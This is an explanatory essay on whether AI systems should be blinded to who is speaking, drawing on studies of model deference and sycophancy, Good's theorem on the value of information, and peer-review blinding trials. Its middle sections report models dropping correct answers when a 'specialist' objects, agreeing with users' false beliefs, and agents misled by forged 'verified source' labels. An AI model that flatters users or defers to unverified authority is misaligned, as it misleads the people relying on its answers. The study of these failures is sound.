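# Should AI systems be blinded to who is speaking?

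## What would it mean to blind an AI system to who is speaking?

Blinding means hiding a speaker's identity from whoever judges what the speaker says. Journal editors do it when they remove authors' names from a manuscript before sending it to reviewers. Some researchers have proposed doing the same for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because these models often change an answer depending on who seems to be asking or objecting. The speaker may be the user, a cited source, an expert, another AI agent or a document's author.

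Suppose a model reads the abstract of a medical study and correctly answers yes to a yes-or-no question that the abstract settles. A second AI assistant, introduced as a specialist in the field, then says the answer is no, without giving a reason or citing a source, and the model switches to no. Tang and Lin (2026) staged many exchanges like this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the objector was introduced as a specialist and 10.0% when the same objection came from an assistant with no description. Apart from some filler text, the two versions differed only in how they described the objector.

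A label is text in the model's input that describes who the speaker is or what standing they have. Labels that suggest expertise or rank are authority cues. So are features of style, such as fluent clinical jargon, that suggest either one without any title.

### Where speaker information enters

Each time a language model responds, software combines all of the model's input into one long sequence of text, and the model continues that sequence. Any information the model gets about a speaker during a conversation comes from that text.

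Much of the information about who is speaking comes from users' own remarks, such as that they are nurses or that they wrote the essay they want graded. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models both parties' full accounts of a dispute and marked the user's account only by calling it "my side" and the other "their side". Those labels were enough to tilt the verdicts towards the user.

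Many assistants also keep a memory of notes on the user or parts of earlier conversations, which the software places before a new question. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the effect of this on 14 models, using invented users and questions written to tempt a model into agreeing with each user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different invented user made little difference, so the effect depended on how well the profile fit the question. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

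In October 2026, OpenAI added a section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools to its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) summarises the guidance as saying that the model should use a person's history to adjust its response, without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the request.

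The pages a model retrieves from the web or a company's files also have speakers, indicated by bylines, letterheads and phrases such as "verified source". When several AI agents work together, each agent's messages may reach the others with a name or job description attached, as the specialist's did.

The software also provides information about the speaker by marking each message with a role. XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, part of the manual for a toolkit used in training models, lists system, user and assistant as the three conventional roles, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS model adds a fourth, the developer. Some roles have more authority than others. OpenAI, in its reference for programmers, describes developer messages as instructions that the model should follow regardless of what the user's messages say. A user can type "I am the developer" into a chat window, but the software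 will still mark the message as the user's. An identity is verified if the system establishes it outside the text of the message, through a login for instance, and is only a label if the message merely asserts it.

### Deference and sycophancy

Deferring to a speaker means moving one's answer towards theirs because of who they are. This is often sensible, and someone who never deferred to a doctor or a mechanic would make many avoidable mistakes. Deference is undue when it goes beyond what the speaker's actual reliability warrants.

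Whether a model should defer to an adviser who disagrees with it depends partly on how often such advisers are right, which the model can't tell from the word "specialist". Suppose a model is, with good reason, 90% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and an adviser has independently concluded that it is no. If advisers of this sort are right 95% of the time, the odds on yes drop from 9 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 against, and the model should switch. If they are right only 70% of the time, yes is still nearly 80% likely, and switching would be undue deference.

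Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of the merits, and it can occur even when the user claims no expertise. Agreement alone does not prove sycophancy, since a model should agree with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

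Most explanations of sycophancy begin with how companies train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks and scores responses accordingly. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. If raters tend to pick the response that agrees with the user, agreement raises the score even when the user is wrong.

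Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this push makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised form of RLHF, the probability that the trained model gives response *y* to prompt *x* is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*))

where π₀ is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Each response thus keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. If the endorsing responses earn more reward on average, a gentle push makes endorsement more common, and if the correcting ones earn more, it makes endorsement rarer. (Under a hard push a few responses with extreme scores can reverse the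 direction.) A model that almost never endorses the error to begin with leaves the training little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour responses that endorse a user's mistake. They added a mistaken user suggestion to factual questions, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Endorsing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others.

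Raters' choices also show that approval training does not always reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human comparisons and measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. It was often widest where the user was right and deserved agreement. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Who the raters are and what the company asks of them seem to matter a good deal. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst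 when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the responses, since that person may share the misconception.

Besides using human raters, companies increasingly have one model score another's responses against a written rubric, which can unintentionally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for agreeable-sounding values such as supportiveness and empathy. The one for social harmony gave credit to responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on twenty such rubrics and on twenty that rewarded the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the first set and 36.9% under the second. They had chosen the twenty values because these seemed likely to produce the effect, and when they drew twenty values at random, the differences went both ways.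 The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much of the sycophancy in commercial models it explains.

### Whom to believe and whom to obey

A speaker's identity can be evidence about what is true, but it also determines who may give instructions. Suppose a plumber inspects a boiler and tells the owner of the house that it is unsafe. The plumber's word deserves more weight on that point, because plumbers know about boilers. But the owner decides whether to replace it, and the plumber may not remove it just because the diagnosis is right. The owner has permission, meaning a speaker's right to instruct, which is separate from how likely the speaker is to be correct.

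An AI agent that handles someone's email can use a sender's identity both to judge whether a message is true and to decide whether to do what it asks. Suppose a message signed by the finance director says that an invoice is overdue and asks the agent to pay it. The signature is some evidence about whether the invoice is overdue. Whether the agent should pay depends on who is allowed to order payments and whether the message really comes from such a person. AI companies set rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level within a "chain of command", and Anthropic names itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as the "principals" of its model Claude. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included a rule that separates believing from obeying. By default,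 any instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool output were to be treated "as information rather than instructions".

The case for blinding depends on what the speaker's identity is used for. The owner could still weigh the reasons for calling the boiler unsafe without knowing the plumber's name or trade, and might weigh them more carefully. But the plumber needs to know who the owner is to know whose order to carry out.

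### Forms of blinding, and two ways to judge them

In single-blind peer review, the reviewers know who wrote the manuscript, but the author does not know who reviewed it, which lets the reviewers be frank. Double-blind review also hides the author's name from the reviewers, so that the author's fame, sex or university cannot sway them. An AI model that weighs a claim is like a reviewer, and the proposal is to hide the speaker's identity from it in the same way.

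In an AI system, blinding and its near relations can take these forms:

- Deleting labels: software strips out names, titles and descriptions before the model reads the text.
- Rewriting the message: a person or program rephrases it so that pronouns, style and passing remarks no longer give the speaker away.
- Asking a fresh copy: the model puts the question, without identities, to a new copy of itself that has not seen the conversation, and uses that copy's answer (self-blinding).
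- Instructing the model to ignore identity: the label stays, along with a request to disregard it.
- Training the model to be unaffected: the label stays, and training discourages the model from responding to it.

A model told to ignore a label has still read it, so it is not blinded in the strict sense. It has to work out what it would have said without the label, which is something people do poorly. Christian and Mazor point to research on hindsight bias, in which people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when an experimenter tells them to set it aside. Rewriting a message can fail to blind the model for the same reason if the original is still in the conversation.

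Training has a different difficulty. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy, which amounts to penalizing responses that endorse a user's false belief. To apply it during training, a developer must reliably detect endorsement, which may be implicit or hedged, and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

Any of these methods can be tested for whether it reduces bias, so that the answer stays the same when only the speaker changes, and for whether it produces better answers. The second test requires questions with known answers. Christian and Mazor's disputes, such as one between flatmates over when to wash up, have no correct verdict, so they can be used to detect bias towards the user but not to test whether a blinded model judges better. Tang and Lin's questions have an answer key, so they can be used for both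 tests.

Removing a speaker's label can reduce a model's bias without improving its accuracy. Imagine a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right on its own, and an expert label that makes it change ten answers it would otherwise have kept. If eight of those changes are from right to wrong and two are from wrong to right, its score falls to 74. If the numbers are reversed, its score rises to 86. The cases differ in selectivity, meaning how much more often the model revises its wrong answers than its right ones. In the first case it revises a tenth of each, and in the second it revises wrong answers sixteen times as often as right ones. Removing the label undoes all ten changes in both cases, so the reduction in bias is the same, but the model gets six more answers right in the first case and six fewer in the second. In Tang and Lin's main test, the specialist label's effect on accuracy ranged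 from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4, depending on the model.

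## When can knowing less lead to a better judgement?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that extra knowledge never makes an ideal reasoner's judgements worse on average, provided that it takes no resources to acquire and that acquiring it changes nothing else. His proof is the main theoretical objection to blinding, because blinding discards the speaker's label, which takes no resources to acquire.

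### Good's argument

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a horse race. The chance that a horse called Eclipse will win is one number given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything a bettor knows about the race. Each number is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one that uses more. Good answered that acting on the fuller evidence does at least as well on average, and typically better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the result back to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

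The proof is short. Suppose a judge has read a message and must choose an answer *a*. Let *P*(*h*, *l*) be the probability that the truth is *h* and the speaker's label is *l*, and let *u*(*a*, *h*) measure how good it is to give answer *a* when the truth is *h*. A judge that sees the label can pick the best answer for each label separately, while a blinded judge must pick one answer to cover them all. Good's result is that

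Σₗ maxₐ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *l*) · *u*(*a*, *h*) ≥ maxₐ Σₗ Σₕ *P*(*h*, *l*) · *u*(*a*, *h*)

where the left side is the expected score with the label and the right side the expected score without it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the left side to a government that sets the best tax for each state, and the right side to one that must set a single tax for the whole country. The first government can't do worse, since it could always choose the same tax everywhere. Savage made the same point about evidence, in a passage that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

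Ahmed and Salow state the proof's assumptions. The judge must choose whatever it expects to turn out best. On seeing the label, it must adopt exactly the probabilities it had already assigned to that case (conditionalisation). It must know in advance that it will do both. Looking at the label must not change anything that affects how its choice turns out, apart from its own beliefs. The judge does not have to think highly of the speaker. A free racing tip is worth hearing even from a poor tipster, so long as the bettor has a definite opinion of how poor the tipster is.

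How much an ideal reasoner loses by not knowing who is speaking depends on how much speakers differ in reliability. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner who knows how reliable the source of each report is with one who sees only the reports and must treat each as coming from an average source. If every source is right 75% of the time, the two learn equally fast. If half the sources are always right and the other half toss a coin, the average is still 75%, but the learner who knows the sources can pick out the ones that are always right.

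More reports can make up for missing names. For yes-or-no questions on which no source tends to mislead, Immorlica and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many times as many reports a learner needs in the long run if it can't see who sent them. By their formula, the limit is about 5 times as many when the average source is right 75% of the time, and about 100 times as many when the average is 51%. (A remark in the paper gives looser figures of 8 and 200.) The limit is not guaranteed if some sources tend to mislead. For example, if half the sources always tell the truth and half always lie, even a million unsigned reports provide no evidence about the answer, although a single report would be enough if the learner knew which kind of source sent it.

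### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. On each question, a speaker also offers an answer. Half of the speakers are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 60% of the time. The agent and the speakers make their errors independently.

| Judge | Score when the speaker is an expert | Score when the speaker is not | Average |
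|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, sees identities | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Blinded, keeps its own answer | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always defers | 90% | 60% | 75% |

A calibrated judge accurately estimates how often each speaker is right. When an expert contradicts this judge, the expert is right 69% of the time, so the judge should switch. A non-expert who contradicts it is right only 27% of the time, so it should keep its answer. A blinded judge can't tell experts from non-experts. It does best to keep its own answer, because it is right more often than the average speaker, who is right 75% of the time. Blinding therefore lowers the calibrated judge's accuracy by five percentage points, but raises accuracy by five points for a judge that would otherwise defer to everyone.

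An agent could also follow anyone labelled an expert and otherwise keep its own answer. With honest labels it matches the calibrated judge. Now let a share *f* of the expert labels be false, so that the people behind them are right only 60% of the time. On messages with an expert label, the agent's score becomes

0.9 · (1 − *f*) + 0.6 · *f* = 0.9 − 0.3*f*

which drops below 80% once *f* exceeds one third. Beyond that point the agent would do better blinded. If the impostors are liars who always give the wrong answer, the score is 0.9 · (1 − *f*), and blinding wins once one label in nine is false. A calibrated judge that knows *f* never needs blinding, because it follows the labels while they are worth following and disregards them afterwards.

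These figures make blinding look more harmful to accuracy than it often is, because they are based on an agent that is equally sure of every answer. An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong has less need to know who is speaking. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the other half, that it can tell which are which, and that the speakers do equally well on both. If blinded, it should keep its own answer on the easy questions and take the speaker's on the hard ones, where even an unknown speaker is right 75% of the time. It then scores 85%. Perfect use of the labels would raise that only to 86.25%. An agent that sees the labels and gives way to every genuine expert, even on easy questions, but otherwise keeps its own answer also scores 85%, so it does no better than the blinded agent.

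### Judges that cannot ignore a label

For many language models, the argument fails at Savage's remark. Being free to ignore an observation protects a judge only if the judge is able to ignore it, and can give it the right weight when using it.

The weight given to a speaker's report has an upper limit, which *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses as a benchmark. If the speaker is right with probability *q*, the report can shift the log-odds of a claim by at most log(*q* / (1 − *q*)). A speaker who is right 90% of the time can therefore multiply the odds by at most 9, and one who is right 60% of the time by at most 1.5. On a yes-or-no question, a report from a speaker who is right half the time should not change the odds.

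*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models, Gemma and Qwen, on a benchmark of this kind. Each multiple-choice question had four options, and the prompt gave a predictor's choice and how often that predictor was right. A predictor with 25% accuracy is only guessing, so its choice should not have influenced the models. If the predictor had 0% accuracy, the models should have moved away from its choice. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. They also moved further towards a predictor with 1% accuracy than towards one with 5%, which no consistent way of weighing sources could produce.

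Those models were given the predictor's accuracy. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Ashkinaze and colleagues with separating two easily confused faults, misjudging how reliable a source is and failing to use a correct estimate of its reliability. Better information about speakers can correct a bad estimate, but it does little for a model that doesn't act on a good one. For such a model, removing the label may be the most practical remedy short of retraining.

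When the problem is a bad estimate of a speaker's reliability, a system can try to learn a better one. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) tested a memory that estimates each adviser's reliability and corrects the estimate after verified feedback. Each correction closes a fraction *v*/(1 + *v*) of the gap between prediction and result, where *v* is the memory's remaining uncertainty, so the estimate changes quickly at first and then settles. The experimenters gave six AI advisers increasing amounts of misleading information. The estimates fell as the advisers' accuracy fell, but did not match it. This approach keeps the information that blinding discards, and is closer to what Good's argument recommends. But the system has to find out afterwards who was right, which a chatbot answering strangers' questions seldom does.

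Human judges have calibration problems too. *Blinded Versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of peer review, concluded that reviewers' preferences for some kinds of author were not based on well-calibrated beliefs.

A judge can also lose by taking true messages at face value. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) gives an example that amounts to this game. A ball is in the left, middle or right box with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and a player may bet a dollar at even odds that it is in the middle. With no further information, the player should decline. An honest helper then says "middle" if the ball is there, "not right" if it is in the left box, and "not left" if it is in the right box. A player who hears "not right" and takes it at face value rules out only the right box, calculates odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the middle,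 and bets. The same happens with "not left", so this player always bets and loses four times in seven. A more careful player would notice that the helper would have said "middle" if the ball were there, and would decline after either of the other messages.

Geanakoplos proves that extra information never harms a player who reasons this way if three conditions hold, and that if any of them fails, there is some decision in which knowing more does harm. The player must never rule out the truth, and must still know whatever it knows in every situation it considers possible. The sets of possibilities that its information leaves open in any two situations must also be either entirely separate or nested one inside the other. "Not right" and "not left" break this last condition, since both leave the middle box open and each leaves open a box that the other excludes.

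Labels can mislead in the same way. Taken at face value, "verified source" means that somebody checked the source. A careful judge also considers who would add that label to a message. A fraudster has a strong reason to add it, while a real specialist writing to a colleague may not mention any credentials.

### When the argument is enough

A judge can sometimes do without knowing who is speaking because the message itself contains better evidence. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should find the geologist far more believable. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and the listener can follow them, the geologist's advantage almost disappears.

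Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Learning that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely. But someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day, because the time matters only through the sprinkler. In the same way, an expert's belief is evidence for a claim because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to be persuaded by good arguments. For a listener who already has the argument,

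*P*(true | argument, expert's belief) = *P*(true | argument)

and the argument "screens off" the expert's authority. Where the equation holds, hiding the speaker costs nothing, and it protects a judge that the speaker's rank would have swayed.

The equation holds only if the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one. To anyone else, Yudkowsky writes, the speaker is uttering "mystical syllables", and the listener has to rely largely on who is speaking. If a language model can check a calculation line by line, it can ignore the mathematician's name. It is less able to check a surgeon's hunch about an unusual scan, because the hunch may rest on thirty years of cases that the surgeon could not write down.

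The argument must also be complete. Yudkowsky notes that good authorities are more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and that a listener can't correct for missing evidence just by studying the evidence presented. Omissions can also be deliberate. For example, a drug company might send an agent three sound trials in which its drug worked and withhold seven in which it didn't. The agent could check every step of the argument and find nothing wrong. Knowing that the company sent the trials is the agent's best reason to ask whether there were others, and blinding would remove that reason.

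Some experiments on deference leave out the argument. In Tang and Lin's experiment, the specialist objected without giving a reason, so the model had the label but no argument to assess. Screening off can't justify blinding in such cases. The case for blinding depends on whether the label improves most of the answers it changes.

### When speakers adapt to the judge

Good's proof also assumes that looking at the information changes nothing else. This assumption can fail when other people know what the judge can see. Wheeler describes a game, devised by Martin Osborne, in which two players earn 2 each as long as neither knows which of two states the world is in. If one player learns the state and the other knows she has, she earns at most 1.5, even though she reasons perfectly. The other player foresees how she will use the information and changes his move.

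Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, analyse a similar problem in the review of projects, such as manuscripts sent to a journal. An evaluator forms an imperfect impression of each project's quality. She chooses beforehand between a blind review and an informed one, in which she sees the author's ability. She cannot commit in advance to a standard for acceptance.

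That inability causes trouble because the author has already done the work by the time a manuscript arrives, and the evaluator can only try to accept good projects. She will sensibly forgive a doubtful impression if she knows the author is able, and distrust a favourable one if she knows the author is weak. Authors anticipate this, so both kinds have less reason to work hard, the able ones because they will probably be accepted anyway and the weak ones because they will probably be rejected. Taylor and Yildirim compare her decisions with an ideal standard that balances encouraging effort against choosing good projects. By that standard, informed review is too lenient with able authors and too strict with weak ones. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard and often gives better incentives, but it withholds information from the evaluator that would help her choose.

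Either effect can be stronger. The evaluator prefers blind review when the pool is stronger, when acceptance is worth a lot to authors, or when her impression of quality is precise. In the opposite cases, she prefers informed review. Precision matters for much the same reason as in Yudkowsky's essay. The more a judge can learn from the work itself, the less it loses by not knowing whose work it is. Taylor and Yildirim also apply the analysis to whether criminal trials should admit evidence of the defendant's character.

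For AI systems, the nearest counterpart is people and companies that write with a model's habits in mind. If a shopping agent believes any page marked "verified source", sellers with the mark don't need to offer evidence, and sellers without it gain little by offering any. Some sellers will forge the mark. In the worked example, the share of false labels would then rise because the agent trusts labels, and an estimate of *f* made last month would be too low. The analysis applies less well to someone who asks a chatbot a single question and doesn't know how it weighs credentials.

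### Conditions for blinding to help

Blinding a judge improves its accuracy when the speakers it defers to are right less often than the judge would be by itself on the same questions. That can happen because too many labels are false, or because the judge defers on questions it had good reason to be sure of. Giving labels too much weight is not by itself a reason for blinding. If the agent in the worked example believed that experts were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, it would still follow the experts and overrule the rest, and it would still score 85%. Even when blinding would improve accuracy, it is better for the judge to learn to use the labels properly, if it can.

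The case for hiding the speaker's identity is stronger when the judge can check the reasons in a message, when it can gather many independent reports to make up for the missing names, and when speakers would otherwise rely on their standing or fake it. The case is weakest when a speaker with a good record, whose identity the system has verified, makes a claim without giving reasons on a subject the judge knows little about.

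Often nobody knows how well a judge uses identities, and then much depends on whether it is blinding or revealing them that needs to be justified. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker argue that peer review should be blind by default because blinding makes science more impartial and credible. Good's theorem implies that blinding is what needs justifying, but only for a judge that meets his assumptions, and a developer can test whether a model does.

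## Did hiding authors' names improve peer review?

Journals and conferences have tested blinding on human reviewers since the 1980s, and how well it seems to work depends on what the experimenters measured. Review is biased if an author's name, sex or country changes the verdict on the same text. It is reliable if different reviewers of the same text agree, and valid if their ratings track the quality of the work. Researchers can't observe quality directly, so they usually judge it by what happens later, such as whether a journal publishes the work or other scientists cite it.

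An early experiment shows how easily bias can be confused with unreliability. Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had published them, using invented names and institutions of no prestige. Three of the journals' editors and reviewers noticed, which left nine papers to go through full review. The journals rejected eight of the nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), who recount the experiment in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, add that a later study by Rothwell and Martyn found that reviewers agreed no more often than chance would predict. If that was also true of these journals, new reviewers might have rejected most of the papers even under the original names. Peters and Ceci had no comparison group to test this.

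### One paper under different names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did have comparison groups. They used a real finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some received a version that named only Smith, others a version that named only Inoua, and the rest a version that named neither.

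The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations had not mentioned an author, so that the name could not influence who agreed to take part. They recommended the following:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Naming an author in the invitation also affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed to review knowing the paper was Inoua's were more lenient. After Huber and colleagues adjusted for this, Inoua's disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage still was.

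In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a similar test at an orthopaedics journal, using a made-up manuscript attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Tomkins and colleagues report that 119 reviewers completed the task and that those who could see the names were significantly more favourable.

Neither experiment shows which rating was right. Smith and Inoua's paper had no known true score, and the ratings from reviewers who saw no name can't be treated as one. Both names were genuine, and a reviewer could reasonably expect a laureate's work to be better than average. If half of ordinary submissions and three-quarters of laureates' submissions are publishable, a reviewer who finds that the text doesn't favor either verdict should put the chance that it is publishable at 50% if it is anonymous and 75% if it is Smith's. Perfectly calibrated reviewers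 could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between the last two rows of the table.

The reviewers' more detailed ratings are harder to explain in this way. Smith's name raised the scores on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can see the figures for themselves, so the author's identity should add little to their judgement, just as a person's authority should add little once we have their complete argument. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person spreads to everything else. Even if reviewers give the name the right amount of weight, an editor who also knows it can give Smith credit for it again, counting the same evidence twice.

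### Trials with real submissions

A single manuscript can't show how names affect reviews across all the papers a journal receives. Tomkins and colleagues studied 500 submissions to WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each submission to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not. They calculated a quality score for each paper from the blinded reviewers' ratings, then measured how much the names predicted the other reviewers' verdicts after accounting for that score.

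A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable verdict by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and one of four large technology companies by 2.10. If a paper otherwise had a 25% chance of a favourable verdict, a famous author would raise that chance to 35%, and one of those companies would raise it to 41%.

These figures may overstate the bias. Each quality score rests on at most two opinions, and the two blinded reviewers of a paper often disagreed. If famous authors do write better papers, a rough score will miss part of the difference, and that part will look like an effect of fame. Reviewers had also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names bid more readily for papers from top universities and companies. Some of them may already have admired the authors' earlier work.

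Tomkins and colleagues revealed the authors' names to all the reviewers once the scores were in, so that they could discuss the papers. The reviewers who had worked blind then changed 41 scores, and those who had seen the names from the start changed 32, a difference small enough to be chance. Learning the names late apparently did not prompt much rethinking, though the number of changes doesn't show whether they favoured famous authors.

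The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a randomised trial from 2019 to 2022. All authors submitted anonymised manuscripts, and the journal added a title page with their details to a random half. It received 3,739 papers and sent 1,432 to reviewers. According to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022), blinded papers received lower ratings on average and fewer invitations to revise. When reviewers saw the authors' details, papers whose first authors lived in richer or more English-proficient countries did much better than the rest. Blinded papers from the two groups did about equally well. However, many reviewers of blinded papers said they knew or suspected who the authors were.

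Fox (2023), in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias*, describes the effect of showing names as a bonus for some authors without a penalty for the others. Papers from less wealthy countries received similar reviews with and without names, while papers from wealthy countries lost their advantage when names were hidden. But journals and conferences have limited space, so a bonus for one group can still leave fewer places for the others.

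Reviewers were more willing to review papers when the authors were unnamed, though Fox's team had worried that they would be less likely to agree. This helped to shorten the average time to a decision by about three and a half days. The Finnish Medical Journal's switch to double-blind review in 2017 made almost no difference to reviewers' willingness. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* reports that 67% of invitations produced a review before the switch and 66% after.

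During the *Functional Ecology* trial, editors still knew who the authors were, and they rejected more than 60% of submissions before review. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors are biased too*, reanalysed the trial's data to study editors' decisions after review. Among papers with high scores, editors were more likely to invite a revision if the first author was a man from a very highly developed country, even after the researchers accounted for reviewers' bias and the paper's quality. They recommend triple-blind review, which also hides authors' identities from editors.

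### Why some trials found little

Other randomised trials have produced weaker or odder results. Between 1987 and 1989, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 *American Economic Review* submissions to blinded or named review. According to a summary by Tomkins and colleagues, authors at the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions fared about the same under both systems, while authors at mid-ranked institutions, foreign authors and those outside universities did better when reviewers knew who they were.

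In 1998 the medical journal *BMJ* sent each of 527 manuscripts to two reviewers and hid the authors' names from one of them. Hiding the names had little effect on the quality of the reports or on the reviewers' recommendations. A 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled six randomised trials of blinding and found no clear effect on the quality of reports or on rejection rates.

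These findings are compatible with a large bias. A rejection rate is an average over all authors, so if names help some authors and hurt others, the average may not change. At WSDM, reviewers who saw names gave an average score of −2.07 on a scale from −6 to 6, and those who did not gave −1.90. The difference was not statistically significant, but the names still predicted which papers did well. Report quality is a separate matter, because a thorough and courteous report can still reach the wrong verdict.

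Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* gives rejection rates for 1,515 double-blinded submissions and nearly 27,000 single-blinded ones. The double-blinded papers were rejected more often at every journal it compares, and almost twice as often at one. Blinding may have exposed weak papers, or researchers with weak papers may have been more likely to choose it. Fox expects this self-selection wherever anonymity is optional, because authors who benefit from being known have the least reason to hide their names. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy are more hopeful about optional anonymity in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (2023). After the trial, the British Ecological Society, which publishes *Functional Ecology*, decided to make double-blind review compulsory at all its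 journals.

The choice of measure can also reverse a result. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* compares researchers whose papers were accepted in 2017 by 56 computer systems conferences, some of which hid authors' names from reviewers. The most experienced author of each paper had more publications, on average, at the conferences that showed names (272 against 231), as one would expect if reviewers favor well-known authors when they can see who they are. But these authors averaged more citations per paper at the conferences that hid names (45.5 against 34.2), which points the other way. Both differences are statistically significant, but they may not be due to the reviewers, because authors also choose where to submit.

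### Biases that shrank and biases that appeared

The most complete comparison is *Blinded Versus Unblinded Review*, a field study by Timothy Pleskac, Ellie Kyung, Gretchen Chapman and Oleg Urminsky. It covered 530 submissions to a conference on judgement and decision-making, most of which were abstracts of about 600 words. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100 reviewers to see the authors' names or not, and each submission received at least three reviews with the names visible and at least three with them hidden.

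Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with senior coauthors, and rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. They also favoured first authors who were PhD students or research scientists. Blinding reduced all of these preferences. Some people would want to keep the preference for PhD students, since it may be a fair allowance for inexperience, but reviewers can't make that allowance without knowing who the author is.

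Other differences were larger under blinding. Both groups of reviewers rated male first authors slightly higher than female ones, and the gap was wider among reviewers who did not see names. Those reviewers also gave lower ratings to submissions with a larger share of men among the coauthors. Since they had not seen the names, the gaps in their ratings probably came from differences in the texts, guesses about the authors, or chance.

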